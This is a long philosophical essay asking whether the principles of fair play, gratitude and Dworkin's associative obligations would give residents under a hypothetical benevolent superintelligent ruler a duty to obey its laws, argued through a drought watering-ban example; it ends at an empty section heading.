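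Like Hobbes's subjects, residents under a superintelligence would owe one another a duty to obey someone outside their arrangement. But Hobbes's subjects have agreed to obey. As Klosko notes, they authorise the sovereign to judge many important matters for them. The residents have authorised nobody. Their duty comes from what they have received, so it depends on whether the rules produce benefits that outweigh the burdens and share them fairly. Hobbes's sovereign would break no covenant by letting half its subjects starve, but under fair play the starving half would owe little or nothing.

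Hobbes thought people could also acquire a sovereign by conquest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that conquerors gain authority over the people they defeat by allowing them to go about their business, because he counted submission as consent. Few philosophers would now accept that submission to a conqueror creates a moral duty. Conquest still matters here because a superintelligence might come to power this way, and its subjects would then have made no arrangement with one another.

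### A scheme that nobody set up

The neighbours in Simmons's story of the well hold a meeting, vote and start digging. A water ban imposed by a superintelligence doesn't begin this way. Since Simmons thinks a cooperative scheme requires a common plan and an awareness of working together, he could say that the hundred households aren't cooperating, and are like prisoners in separate cells who each do what the guard tells them.

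People can cooperate under rules that an outsider wrote. Suppose a port authority confines passengers to their ship during an epidemic and, without consulting them, issues a rota that gives each cabin ten minutes of hot water a day. The tank holds enough that one long shower would still leave hot water for everyone else. A passenger who showers for an hour every night while the others keep to their ten minutes seems to take advantage of them, though none of them wrote the rota or chose to be confined. Someone who agrees with Simmons may reply that the others have a claim on her only if they keep to the rota as a common effort. Even on that view, it doesn't matter that the port authority wrote the rota.

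Tosi considers the related problem of how a state first acquires authority. Before it has provided any benefits, nobody has an obligation of fair play to obey it. He suggests that a small group might set up a scheme and gradually extend its benefits and burdens to others. Or perhaps another principle, such as consent, explains how the state's authority began, and fair play explains why later generations are subject to it.

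If a superintelligence took over, neither explanation would apply on the first day. The residents' only reasons to save water would be the threat of a fine and perhaps the good sense of the rule. But by the end of a dry summer, each would have used water that the others had saved, so Hart's principle could apply.

If people acquired duties merely by putting up with a usurper, they would owe them to one another, which may make the idea less objectionable. Suppose an occupying army rations bread in a captured city. A family that cheats on its ration may wrong the families that keep to theirs, but it does not follow that anyone wrongs the army by plotting to drive it out.

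### Rule without elections

Simmons limits fair play to reasonably democratic communities because he thinks the principle applies only where people can see their society's political workings as "a voluntary cooperative venture". This reason may not exclude every unelected ruler. Suppose a national charity appoints the captain of a volunteer lifeboat crew. The crew did not elect him and cannot dismiss him, but they can surely see the rescues as their own venture.

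Unlike the volunteers, however, who can leave the crew, most citizens cannot easily leave their state, whether or not it holds elections. Voting lets people who can't leave help decide what they do together. Residents under a nonhuman ruler in the full sense can't vote to dismiss it. If they could, they would keep the final authority, and the superintelligence would be more like a hired engineer than a ruler.

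The residents might still have some influence over what the scheme is for. Suppose the ruler asks them every spring whether they would rather have green lawns or a lake deep enough for swimming, then works out the rules that would best achieve what most of them want. They could plausibly describe the summer ban as their own project, run by a very capable manager. But if the ruler doesn't ask, because it can predict which they will enjoy more, they are beneficiaries of somebody else's project, even if the prediction is right every time.

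Simmons's reason therefore seems to exclude a ruler that sets its subjects' purposes, but perhaps not one that consults them and adopts theirs. Even the consultative ruler would have trouble meeting his standard, because he thinks the "centrality and apparent independence of governments" already make it unnatural for citizens to see politics as working together, and a superintelligence would be more central and more independent than any parliament.

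The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets a lower standard: members need only be able to reasonably regard their polity as a cooperative enterprise for mutual benefit. Residents who know that the reservoir lasts because they all use less water could reasonably see their polity this way, no matter who issues the ban. Klosko's three conditions do not mention voting either. So the democratic limit is a serious obstacle mainly for people who share Simmons's strict view of cooperation, and they already doubt that most citizens of democracies have a duty of fair play.

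### Who decides each household's share

People who depend on one reservoir will disagree about fair shares. One household grows vegetables, another has a sick child who needs frequent baths, and a third thinks neither should get extra. If each household decided its own share, most would favour themselves, and nobody could tell who was cheating and who sincerely believed they deserved more.

Klosko argues that political obligation has to be an obligation to do something in particular, not just an obligation of some kind, and that other theories struggle to explain this. If Grey does Jones a large favour, she owes him some appropriate response, but he can't specify it, just as he couldn't tell her what gift to buy him. Tacit consent is often just as vague. A woman who votes only to keep out a worse candidate has not clearly agreed to obey whoever wins.

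Klosko thinks fairness can determine the content of the duty when a scheme supplies indispensable public goods that require "regulated cooperation". The reservoir in a drought seems to be such a case, because the residents need a common decision about how much water each may use.

Klosko follows Raz in holding that political authority requires people to act on the state's judgement instead of their own, though they need not change their minds. In his example, Jones thinks driving on the left is more efficient, but she must drive on the right if the government says so. Obeying is in her interest, since driving on the left by herself would be disastrous. If people should accept a common decision because they need one, a superintelligence that knows the flow of every stream would be well qualified to make it. The decision need not come from a mind. If the households drew lots for watering days,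 a household that ignored the result would treat the others unfairly, even though the lottery takes no part in the scheme.

A lottery works because the households would regard any of its possible results as fair. But large families and market gardeners may both claim the biggest allocation, and they may agree on every fact about the reservoir and still disagree about what matters most. A democrat will say that the residents should make this choice, and that voting gives each person's view equal weight.

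A defender of fair play can reply that several divisions might be fair enough. The ruler could choose among them, as a lottery could, but its choice couldn't make an unfair division fair. This reply is plausible when the range of fair divisions is wide. The democrat may still be right that the residents ought to choose. But while the ruler's division is in force and the others follow it, a household that ignores it still takes advantage of them.

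Someone also has to judge whether a division is fair. If the ruler decides, fairness no longer limits what it can demand, and if each resident decides for herself, the duty no longer has a fixed content. Human states have the same problem and cope with it imperfectly through courts, elections and a press in which people can dispute decisions. The subjects of a superintelligence would especially need something similar, because they might be unable to follow the reasoning behind their allocations. A resident might then receive a fair share but have little reason to believe it was fair.

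### When nobody can cheat

A superintelligence might detect every open tap, and residents might then obey the ban only to avoid the fine. Durning objects that benefits create no duty of fair play if mere compliance could produce them, and that objection would then apply to everyone. Simmons makes a similar point about existing states. According to Arneson, Simmons argues that people who provide the benefits of the rule of law lack the intentions of cooperators, so their actions put no one under an obligation.

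The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to Durning by asking whether a polity could survive if its members saw one another only as government customers who complied under threat. A human state probably couldn't. The police can't watch everyone, so public order depends on people who would mostly behave anyway. But a superintelligence might be able to keep order among people who cared nothing for one another, so this response may not work under a nonhuman ruler.

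A better reply is that people can face a penalty and still act from other motives. Hardly anyone refrains from murder because of the prison sentence. Many residents might willingly hold back as long as the others do, and the meters would give them reason to expect that the others will. They would be cooperating, even though the ruler would fine them if they stopped.

Suppose the meters fail for a week in August and everyone knows it. If most households keep their sprinklers off, their neighbours have good evidence that they were not acting only out of fear. A resident who waters that week takes advantage of people who intend to cooperate. If nearly everyone waters, the evidence is less clear. They may never have cooperated, or they may have been willing to cooperate only when they could be sure that others would too.

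Even people who comply only out of fear may have a complaint. Suppose an employer deducts a worker's tax before paying her. She can't evade the tax and resents paying it. If she learns that a colleague has escaped the same tax with a false declaration, she can object that he uses the roads she pays for, and this objection doesn't seem to depend on her having paid willingly. A follower of Simmons might reply that she should complain to the tax office about its uneven enforcement, but she could reasonably complain about her colleague too.

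The case changes if the ruler prevents violations instead of punishing them. If it closes a valve on every sprinkler, the residents still have brown lawns, but they haven't held back, because they had no choice. Hart's principle gives rights to people who have "submitted" to restrictions, and it is doubtful that having one's water shut off counts as submitting. A hold-out also has no way to violate the restriction. The more the ruler relies on prevention, the less the benefits depend on anyone's restraint, and the closer the arrangement comes to the provider case.

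### From a duty among subjects to a right to rule

The argument so far gives the ruler no rights of its own. Tosi (2017), in *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority*, tries to derive them from the duties that members have to one another. He thinks a legitimate state has four rights over its subjects:

- a claim to their obedience;
- a liberty to enforce its directives;
- a power to change their rights and duties;
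- an immunity against losing these rights.

The power to create duties is the hardest to explain. If I put myself in danger, I may give you a duty to rescue me, but only as a side effect. A legislature is supposed to create duties directly, as a person does by making a promise.

Tosi's explanation begins with a neighbourhood well, whose users adopt a rule that lets one of them, Jones, assign emergency repairs. When he fairly picks someone, she has a duty to do the work. She owes it to the other neighbours to submit to the scheme's rules, including the one that gives Jones this power, even though he has no natural authority over her. On this view, a legislature gets its power to change a speed limit in the same way.

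Jones is one of the neighbours, but Tosi's reasoning does not seem to require this. A rule could presumably give the same power to a hired engineer who drinks bottled water, or to a superintelligence. Tosi adds that a lawbreaker commits two wrongs, one against every member of the scheme and one against whoever holds the separate claim to obedience. The rules could give this claim to a legislature, a monarch or some other office. Hobbes similarly thought that subjects who depose their sovereign break faith with one another and also take from the sovereign what they had given it. Anyone who doubts that a superintelligence can be wronged could assign the claim to obedience to the residents as a body.

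The extension is harder to defend if the superintelligence wrote the rule that makes it the lawmaker. Tosi's argument would then depend on whether the whole system, including that rule, gives its subjects a fair return for their burdens. He counts being told what to do as one of these burdens, and it is presumably heavier when people can't remove the ruler. Some people would refuse to give up self-government for any amount of water. The ruler could also lose its authority later, because Tosi allows that a directive may end that authority by making the scheme unfair.

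Tosi's conditions for the existence of such rules raise another difficulty. Following Hart's theory of law, he says that in a system like a state's, ordinary participants need only recognise the rules as valid, while officials must regard them as requirements that people ought to follow. If a superintelligence were the only official, the existence of the rules would depend on its having this attitude, and it is unclear whether an AI could. The residents might solve the problem by regarding the rules in this way themselves, but the rules' existence would then depend more on their attitudes than it does on citizens' attitudes in Tosi's account of existing states.

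The immunity is the most troubling of the four rights. Tosi argues that subjects can end the state's authority over them only by paying off their debt of fairness or by using a procedure the rules provide, such as a constitutional amendment. If a superintelligence's rules contained no procedure for removing it, the residents' years of restraint would seem to entrench its authority. But Tosi derives all the ruler's rights from the subjects' claims on one another, and people can usually waive their claims. If all the residents released one another from the rule that names the ruler, its rights would no longer have a basis in fair play. It is less clear whether a majority could do this, since it may not be able to waive the minority's claims.

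### Which commands would the duty cover?

If Tosi is right that a scheme can give its lawmaker a genuine moral power, the duty might seem to cover any command the ruler issued. In Klosko's version of the theory, however, virtually all citizens ought to act in accordance with virtually all laws for reasons that vary from law to law, not because they are laws. *Content Independence and Political Obligation* (Klosko 2022) quotes Leslie Green, who calls content-independence a necessary feature of any argument for political obligation. If Green is right, Klosko defends a substitute for political obligation that covers most of the same conduct.

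His "virtually all" refers to the laws of existing states, and it might not hold for a superintelligence's laws. If the duty comes from burdens that people bear for one another, it most clearly covers the watering ban, the tax that pays for the pumps, and quarantine rules. It doesn't cover an order to bow to the ruler's emblem, because nobody benefits from other people's bowing. The law against murder is an awkward fit because, as Tosi concedes, it is no great burden for most people, so the extra liberty a murderer takes is only a minor violation of fair play. He thinks harsh punishment for murder needs another justification, such as desert or utility.

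A benevolent ruler would probably also make laws for people's own good. Suppose it forbids smoking, even alone at home. When the resident's neighbours give up cigarettes, they protect their own lungs, not hers. If she smokes in her kitchen, she does not take advantage of them, unless they share the cost of her treatment. Fair play would therefore not cover many of the laws such a ruler might make.

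Tosi's reply about the lifeboat could justify a smoking ban that many of the neighbours made a condition of their cooperation. It does not extend to laws that reflect only the superintelligence's preferences, because the superintelligence takes no part in the scheme and the residents do not need to win its cooperation.

A rule may also look useless because the ruler understands something that its subjects don't. Perhaps watering on Tuesdays damages the aquifer in a way that no human hydrologist has noticed. In that case, the neighbours who leave their sprinklers off on Tuesdays are protecting the resident's water, and she may owe them the same restraint, even though none of them can see the point of the rule. But if the ruler never explains the ban, she cannot tell it apart from a whim.

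## Does fair play still bind people when the ruler supplies the benefits itself?

In the provider case, the superintelligence desalinates seawater with its own machines, pipes as much as anyone wants to every house, and asks the residents only to obey its laws. Suppose it keeps the old ban on watering lawns. Ninety-nine households obey and their lawns turn brown, while the hundredth leaves its sprinkler on. The neighbours may be as annoyed as they were when the reservoir was low, but the hundredth household isn't using water that they saved.

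### Taking what cost nobody anything

Under the principle of fair play, a person's duty depends on what other people gave up. Simmons traces the debt to the fact that "others have sacrificed to allow him to benefit". Tosi argues that if the participants bear no cost in supporting a scheme, someone who gives nothing back may be ungrateful but isn't unfair, because he owes no debt of fairness.

The ninety-nine households do bear a burden, but it doesn't produce anything the hold-out uses. Michael Huemer's version of the principle would release the hold-out, because it requires the other participants' burdens to be "causally necessary" to the good. Tosi rejects that version because people who need one another's help may have to accept one another's useless rules. But suppose Huemer's lifeboat has an automatic pump that keeps it dry, and the passengers bail anyway because Bob told them to. A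 passenger who sits still takes nothing from those who bail, and no passenger needs another's help, so Tosi's reason for accepting useless rules doesn't apply.

The neighbours can still object that one household has an exemption they lack. Tosi distinguishes fair play from fairness in general with the example of a school basketball game, where the players can play fair even if one school comes from an unfairly wealthy district. Enforcing a pointless ban unevenly may likewise be unfair, but the neighbours should take that up with the ruler, who could enforce the ban evenly or repeal it.

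Simmons observed that citizens commonly think they buy public benefits from a central authority with their taxes. For existing states this is at best half true, since the authority has little to sell that citizens did not pay for or produce by their own good behaviour. If a nonhuman ruler supplied the benefits with its own machines, they would come from the centre, but residents would not be buying them, because the ruler would not need their taxes. A resident who felt indebted to the ruler and not at all to her neighbours would be right about who supplied the benefits.

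### How much of the benefit people produce

The calculation for the hundred households can show where the duty ends between the coordinator case and the provider case. Let *s* be the share of the 3 units that depends on the residents' restraint, and suppose the ruler supplies the rest whatever they do. If every household holds back, each still receives 3 units, gives up 1 and nets 2. If none does, each now nets 3(1 − *s*) instead of 0. The gain from holding back together is therefore 2 − 3(1 − *s*), or 3*s* − 1, so the households gain by cooperating only if *s* is greater than one third.

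| Share that depends on restraint (*s*) | Each household's gain if all hold back instead of none | What a lone hold-out gets from the other ninety-nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.97 |
| 0.9 | 1.70 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| 1/3 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | 0.59 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

When *s* is 0.9, the ruler only tops up the reservoir, and the hold-out takes advantage of its neighbours almost as much as before. When *s* is 0.2, the ban makes everyone worse off, because each household would have 2.4 units if they all watered their lawns and has only 2 if they all hold back.

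The hold-out still gets 0.59 units from its neighbours in that case. It can't turn them down, because they arrive through the same pipe as the rest of its water. This makes it hard to apply the view of a defender of fair play whom Simmons imagines, who says that people unwilling to do their part should not take even insignificant benefits. Klosko's *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (2025) proposes a "benefit condition", under which it is fair to demand a return only if the benefits are at least as great as the burden of making that return. Asking for 1 unit in return for 0.59 fails this test. The condition is met here only if *s* is at least about 0.337, slightly above the point at which the scheme becomes worthwhile for the households as a group. If shares are proportional to benefits, as Simmons suggests, the hold-out might owe a few weeks without watering. The residents would do better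 to ask for the ban's repeal, and a benevolent ruler would grant it.

When *s* is 0, the hold-out takes nothing from anyone, so it is no longer free riding. It still nets 1 unit more than each of its neighbours, as it does at every value of *s*, because a green lawn is worth 1 unit. The neighbours therefore have as much to envy as before.

The calculation assumes that the ruler supplies its share whatever the residents do. The ruler might instead switch on its machines only if the reservoir ran low. The hold-out would then use water that its neighbours had saved, but it would have had just as much if they had saved none, so they don't seem to have given it anything. The answer changes if the residents save water because they want their town to supply itself, a benefit the ruler's machines can't produce for them. A household that shares this aim but leaves the saving to others takes advantage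 of them. One that doesn't care about the aim is more like Oscar, another tenant in Simmons's gardening story, who hates neatly trimmed yards and so doesn't seem to benefit from his neighbours' work.

### What people would still owe one another

The value of *s* varies by good. A superintelligence can make more fresh water, but it can't easily make more lake shore. Suppose a small beach has room for twenty families at a time and the ruler issues a rota. A family that turns up every day uses space that others left free by following the rota, so *s* is 1 for the beach even if it is 0 for the water. Human attention is also scarce. If a public meeting allows each speaker three minutes, someone who talks for half an hour uses up time that others gave up by being brief. In such cases, residents owe their neighbours compliance as they would in the coordinator case.

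Refraining from violence fits the theory less well. Where the ruler's machines can't stop every assault, people are safe partly because others leave them alone. But the duty not to hit people does not depend on any scheme and, like the duty not to murder, is easy for most of us to keep. Sabotage is similar. Someone who wrecks a desalination plant wrongs his neighbours by cutting off their water, whether or not they have ever restrained themselves for his sake. Looking after shared systems in smaller ways does take some effort. If the drains stay clear because residents carry their cooking fat to a depot, a resident who pours hers down the sink is a free rider.

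Fair play would thus support a short code covering noise, queues, building plots, beaches and drains, but not a water ban, a general income tax or military service. A capable provider would have little reason to impose any of those last three.

Klosko's version might support even less, because it covers benefits that people never sought only if those benefits are indispensable. In his survey, *The Moral Obligation to Obey the Law*, Klosko raises the difficulty that states also provide museums and recreational facilities, which are not indispensable. When the ruler supplies the benefits itself, people's cooperation might produce little besides dispensable benefits like these. Residents may still owe one another quiet at night, since sleep is probably indispensable. But people can do without the beach, so the rota for using it would bind only the families who choose to go there.

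A defender of a general duty could follow Tosi and judge the legal system as a whole, hoping that the useful rules will extend the duty to the useless ones. But the rules together may also leave people worse off. If the beach rota increases each household's welfare by 0.3 units and the lawn ban reduces it by 0.4, the two together leave each household 0.1 worse off, and the residents would do better to keep the rota and drop the ban.

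### Benefits with conditions attached

A ruler could cut off the water of anyone who broke its laws. Each resident would then have a strong reason to obey, but the residents would still not form a cooperative scheme, because none of them would contribute to the others' supply.

If a resident could live well enough without the ruler's water and agreed to obey in order to get it, she would have made an exchange. Any resulting duty would rest on her consent, and she would owe it to the ruler. If she couldn't live without the water, the ruler's condition would be closer to a threat. Klosko recalls Hart's example of a gunman who demands fifty dollars from Smith. Smith is obliged to pay, in the sense that the alternative is much worse, but has no obligation to do so. A resident who obeys only to keep her water is in a similar position.

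Whether the ruler is making an offer or a threat seems to depend on what people would have had otherwise. A superintelligence that proposes to supply extra water to households with their own wells is making an offer. If it fences off a reservoir they already used and then sets terms for using it, it is threatening them. An offer can come to resemble a threat over time, because the wells may have silted up after thirty years of free water.

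The ruler might own the water, like the single owner in Daniel McDermott's version of the well. Tosi holds that if such an owner had posted rules under which newcomers could use the well, anyone who took water would have a duty of fair play, however few people supported the well. A ruler that published its terms might create the same duty, but Tosi's condition about costs still applies. The owner had to dig the well. If the machines run at no cost to the ruler or anyone else, the residents have no duty of fair play.

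The ruler also decides by itself what residents must do in return. Klosko (2025) imagines that Clara's neighbours trim the trees on her street and then demand that she paint the firehouse red. Even if painting is no more work than trimming, he thinks the demand is unfair because they chose the task without consulting her. He allows the organisers of a potluck supper to decide what counts as a suitable contribution, because a guest who dislikes their terms can stay at home. Residents who depend on the ruler for water can't opt out in this way. For goods that people can't refuse, Klosko would settle disagreements about contributions by democratic procedures, which a nonhuman ruler does not offer.

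The ruler might instead set a condition for the whole town, keeping everyone's taps running only if at least ninety households bow to its emblem each morning. The neighbours' bowing then helps supply water to a household that refuses. Similarly, a gunman might agree to release a busload of passengers once they had collected a thousand dollars between them. A passenger who hid his wallet would leave the others to pay for his freedom, and they could reasonably resent it. So the residents might owe it to one another to take turns bowing. This would give the ruler no more right to their obedience than the gunman has to the money, and the duty would end if they all agreed to resist. A benevolent ruler would have no reason to set such terms.

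### Benefits without exit

People could refuse some of the ruler's benefits by growing their own food or declining its medicine, but they couldn't refuse clean air or policing. If one ruler governed the whole planet, they couldn't emigrate to avoid those benefits either.

On Simmons's view, a person can willingly accept a benefit she couldn't have avoided, so lack of exit doesn't settle whether she has a duty of fair play. But she must understand that a cooperative scheme provides the benefit. Simmons thinks many citizens of existing states have no such duty because they fail to see their fellow citizens' part in what they receive. If the ruler supplies the benefits itself, a resident who looked into it would find that her fellow citizens had no part, so she would have no duty either. If she wrongly believed that her neighbours supplied the water, she might accept it in the spirit Simmons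 requires, but there would still be nobody to whom she owed anything in return.

Klosko's account looks more promising, since it doesn't require acceptance and the provider's goods are as indispensable as any state's. But his first condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, is that the goods be worth "the recipients' effort in providing them", and a provider's subjects make no such effort. Anne owed her fellow citizens something in return for national defence because they bore the burden of it. If the ruler's drones guard the border and no resident serves or pays, she and her neighbours are equally protected, but none of them has done anything for the others. The younger woman in Klosko's 2025 article, who must begin two years of military service at eighteen, would have no such burden to share.

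The claim that subjects benefit from a ruler may also be weaker if they cannot leave. Klosko cites Simmons's later argument that goods benefit a person on balance only if she does not too strongly dislike what she must give up for them or how she gets them. It is safe to presume that everyone wants clean water, but much less safe to presume that everyone wants it from a ruler they can neither dismiss nor escape. Some people would sincerely prefer a poorer life in a town that governed itself.

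### Better schemes that nobody adopted

Calvin Normore complains that fair play is conservative, because people might have gained more from a different scheme. His complaint is stronger when the ruler could replace the scheme at will. Suppose *s* is 0.9 and the ruler could easily supply all the water itself, but doesn't. Every household nets 2 units under the ban when it could have 3 and a green lawn. Each still owes its neighbours restraint, because they saved the water it actually uses.

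The encyclopedia's answer, that people bound by fair play may still try to change the scheme, is a good one where protest has some chance of success. Under a ruler that ignored protest, people would be allowed to try but would certainly fail. Even so, Normore's complaint does not seem to release a household from its duty to its neighbours, who are stuck with the same inferior scheme when it was the ruler who could have given them all a better one.

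A related problem is that fair play usually compares a scheme with no scheme at all, which lets a ruler improve its standing by eliminating alternatives. Suppose the residents could run their own pumps and net 1.8 units each, while the ruler's scheme nets them 0.5. Once the pumps have rusted and the last engineer has retired, the only alternative is nothing, and 0.5 looks reasonable even though the ruler's scheme has not improved. A defender of fair play could avoid this by counting alternatives that the ruler destroyed or allowed to decay.

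### Gratitude to the provider

A resident who has had free water all her life may still feel that she owes the ruler something. That is closer to gratitude than to fair play. Gratitude doesn't require a cooperative scheme, and she would owe it to the ruler rather than to her neighbours.

Most philosophers who have considered gratitude as a ground of political obligation think it too weak. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, argues that a debt of gratitude is usually too vague to require anything as specific as obedience. He quotes M. B. E. Smith, who grants that cheerful obedience may be the clearest way to show gratitude to a government but denies that a grateful person must choose the clearest way. Nannerl Henry replies that people must repay this particular debt with obedience because governments can't provide their services without it. Simmons answers that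 someone who obeys often, but not always, also helps meet that need. A benefactor's greatest need doesn't determine what we owe him. If Jones once helped me and now depends on a kidney machine, I may repay him without helping him get treatment.

Henry's argument is strongest for human governments, which depend on obedience, and does not apply to a provider whose machines run whether or not anyone obeys.

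McDermott (2004), in *Fair‐Play Obligations*, assumes that people who benefit from others' efforts have a moral reason to reciprocate, at least sometimes, but denies that the providers gain a right to reciprocation. If this is also true of a nonhuman provider, a resident who never gave anything back might be behaving badly, but the ruler would have no right to demand a return.

Simmons also doubts that citizens owe governments gratitude. He thinks people owe gratitude only to a benefactor who made some special effort or sacrifice and did not act for disqualifying reasons, such as a wish to win votes. But governments spend money that citizens have already paid in taxes, and institutions may not have reasons of their own. Someone who honestly didn't want the benefits, or didn't want them from that source, would owe nothing either. The one exception he can imagine is Hart's absolute monarch,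 Rex, if Rex makes great sacrifices for his subjects out of good motives. Since Rex's private and official capacities are the same, his subjects' gratitude to him might count as political obligation.

A superintelligence is more like Rex than like a modern government in that it has no officials with motives of their own, and we are supposing that any motives it has are benevolent. But Rex gives something up, and a superintelligence might not. Simmons describes a medical student who saves an accident victim by driving him twenty miles over rough roads, which damages the suspension of the student's new Porsche. The student had a duty to help, but the victim still owes him at least the cost of the repair. If the journey had cost the student nothing, the victim would owe him warm thanks, but it is hard to say what else he would owe.

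Simmons's condition may be slightly too strict, since people thank strangers for help that took no effort. Dropping it would not help the ruler much, because owing thanks is far less than owing lifelong obedience. Someone could measure the debt by the size of the benefit and conclude that the subjects owe the ruler a great deal, but would still have to show that they owe it obedience, which the ruler doesn't need.

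A ruler that has other uses for its energy and machines may give something up by providing benefits. But a superintelligence that cared only about its subjects' good would give up nothing it wanted by serving them. Comparing the ruler to a parent doesn't do much to support its claim on its subjects either. Simmons thinks children owe no gratitude to rich parents who pay for every advantage but leave all the affection to the servants.

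The people who designed and tested the ruler may have made sacrifices, and residents could well owe them gratitude. Simmons holds that when politicians make personal sacrifices for the public, we owe any gratitude to them as private individuals and not to their government. The same should be true of the ruler's engineers, and obeying the ruler does not repay them.

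## How can membership of a political community create a duty to obey its law?

If the ruler's machines make all the water, a household that breaks the watering ban takes nothing from its neighbours, so fair play gives them no claim against it. But some duties don't depend on who supplied what. A woman may owe her sick brother a visit because he is her brother, even if he has never done much for her. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin thought that citizens have a duty to obey the law for a similar reason. Simmons (2000), in *Associative Political Obligations*, remarks that Edmund Burke's words on the subject would fit easily into recent work. Burke, an eighteenth-century politician, held that people have duties to their country without having agreed to them, as children do to their parents. He believed that God assigns everyone their place, and Dworkin tried to explain the duty without that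 belief.

### Dworkin's objections to consent and fair play

Dworkin doubts that states can rightly punish people for breaking the law unless those people have a duty to obey it. He therefore accepts the traditional view that a state is legitimate only if its subjects have political obligations. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Dworkin, selection from Law's Empire*, he thinks a theory of the duty has to explain how people acquire it without choosing it, why they owe it especially to their own government and fellow citizens, and why it can hold even when their other reasons favour disobedience.

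In Dworkin's view, tacit consent does not explain the duty to obey, because people who stay where they are have not agreed to anything if their only alternative was to "build a life from nothing under a foreign flag". A duty to support just institutions faces the problem of particularity, because it does not explain why people have a special duty to obey the law of their own state.

Dworkin grants that fair play avoids this problem, since it connects people to the community that benefits them, but he has two other objections to it. Like Nozick, he denies that people can incur obligations by receiving benefits they did not seek and would have turned down. If a philosopher parks a sound truck outside your house and broadcasts an excellent lecture, you do not owe him a fee. Dworkin also asks what citizens must be better off than. Hardly any state could pass the test if they must be better off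 than under any alternative system, but almost any state would pass if they need only be better off than with no social organisation at all. The same difficulty arose with the ruler that let the residents' pumps rust until the only alternative to its own scheme was no scheme at all.

### From a bare community to a true one

Dworkin thinks that social practice gives members of certain groups, such as family, friends and neighbours, special responsibilities to one another, which he calls associative obligations. Faggion (2020) notes in *Why a Hedgehog Cannot Have Political Obligations* that, for Dworkin, even friendship, which people choose, is not like joining a club. Two colleagues might have lunch together, one might lend the other a car, and they might sit up late talking about a divorce. After ten years it would be wrong for one to miss the funeral of the other's father, though neither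 could say exactly when that became a duty.

Social practice also decides who belongs to a group in the first place, usually by birth, geography or shared history. Dworkin calls a group that meets only these tests a "bare" community. Its members have genuine obligations to one another only if it is also a "true" community, which requires that they treat their duties in four ways:

1. The duties are special. Members owe them to one another and not to everybody.
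2. The duties are personal. Each member owes them directly to every other member, not just to the group as a whole.
3. The duties flow from a general concern for the members' well-being, so people don't regard them as a fixed list of terms.
4. The concern is equal, so the group's practices treat no member's interests as mattering less than another's.

A group can have a hierarchy and still show equal concern for its members. A ship's captain can give orders that are final, as long as the arrangement serves the deckhand's interests as much as the captain's. A family that sends its sons to school and keeps its daughters at home to clean does not show equal concern, even if everyone in it is fond of everyone else.

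Dworkin's conditions for political obligation concern the best interpretation of a group's practices. He writes that they are not "psychological" conditions, so citizens need not love one another or even know who the other members are. To interpret a practice, in his sense, is to find a purpose that fits what people do and also shows the practice at its best. In his example, men lift their hats to one another. Few of them may ever have thought about why, but an observer can still argue that the custom is best understood as a way of showing respect, and perhaps that it should change if it only ever shows respect to the rich.

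Someone could interpret a country in the same way. Suppose its hospitals treat everyone, its courts apply the same rules to a tenant as to her landlord, and taxpayers in every province pay to rebuild one destroyed by an earthquake. Many of those taxpayers grumble, and few have met anyone from the ruined province. Their practices may still be best understood as expressing equal concern, so Dworkin can call millions of strangers a true community. The conditions are about how members treat one another, which leaves open whether people can meet them under laws that an outsider makes.

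### Accident, rulebook and principle

Dworkin describes three kinds of political community and asks which could meet the four conditions. In the simplest, people regard their association as an accident of history or geography. Suppose a landslide cuts off a valley and its inhabitants pool their food until the road reopens. They would deal with outsiders instead if that did more good or got them more food. They don't see their duties to one another as special.

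People in a rulebook community accept special duties to one another, but only those that their agreed procedures have laid down. They see the rules as a compromise between opposing interests, and their duties do not come from concern for one another. Suppose a town of this kind bans sprinklers during a drought and the ban does not mention hoses. A resident who waters all night with a hose has done nothing her neighbours can object to, though they may wish they had drafted the ban more carefully.

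Members of a community of principle think they share principles that their rules only partly express. The resident's neighbours could say that the point of the ban was to share a scarce supply fairly, and that she owes them restraint with the hose too. She might disagree with them about what fairness requires, and much of the politics in such a community consists of such arguments. Dworkin thinks that only this community meets all four conditions, because its members owe their duties specially to one another, those duties go beyond the written rules, and the principles have to cover everybody.

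Many citizens would more readily recognise their own country in Dworkin's rulebook model. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes suggest that the model also captures something about how modern states ought to work, since these states must find terms on which people with very different convictions can live together. If most states are rulebook communities, Dworkin's argument implies that their citizens have no associative duty to obey the law.

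### Integrity

Dworkin says integrity is the distinctive virtue of a community of principle. Integrity requires the state to "speak with one voice", so if it relies on a principle to protect some people, it must extend the same principle to everyone.

Dworkin argues for integrity using what he calls a checkerboard statute. Suppose a country is evenly divided over abortion, and its legislature compromises by forbidding abortion only to women born in odd-numbered years. Dworkin thinks the law could be fair, because it gives each side a proportionate influence on the outcome. He also thinks each side could prefer it on grounds of justice, because it prevents some of what that side sees as injustices. Yet most of us would reject it immediately. Dworkin concludes that its fault is a lack of integrity, because the state must accept a principle to justify one half of the law and reject the same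 principle to justify the other. A rule that lets odd-numbered houses water on Mondays and even-numbered houses on Tuesdays is different, because a single principle of equal shares justifies all of it.

Westmoreland (1991), in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, replies that justice alone condemns the checkerboard abortion law. He thinks Dworkin reaches the opposite conclusion only by treating justice as minimizing the total number of injustices, a view that could permit a state to convict an innocent person to prevent worse injustices elsewhere. Dworkin rejects that view in the rest of his work. And if a state did adopt it, the checkerboard law would consistently apply one principle, so it would not violate integrity. This is a serious objection to integrity as a separate value. It weakens Dworkin's account of membership less, because that account could perhaps rely on equal concern alone.

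The argument from integrity starts from the practice of citizenship, which includes a responsibility to be faithful to the community's law. In a true community, the responsibilities that social practice attaches to membership are moral obligations. A community that honours integrity is a true one, because it applies the same principles to all its members and so shows them equal concern. On this argument, its citizens therefore have a moral obligation to obey its law.

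On this argument, the resident with the dry lawn ought to keep her sprinkler off even when the reservoir is full, because the ban is a decision her community has made for all its members. She has this duty whether or not her neighbours have saved her any water, and even if the ban is not perfectly just. The duty is not absolute, so she may use water to put out a grass fire.

Dworkin also uses the argument to defend his theory of law. Only communities of principle can be legitimate, he reasons, and the United States is legitimate despite its faults, so we should interpret American law as expressing a coherent set of principles. But someone who is surer that American law is a patchwork of political compromises than that the American state is legitimate can agree that only communities of principle are legitimate and conclude that the United States is not.

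### Are citizens enough like a family?

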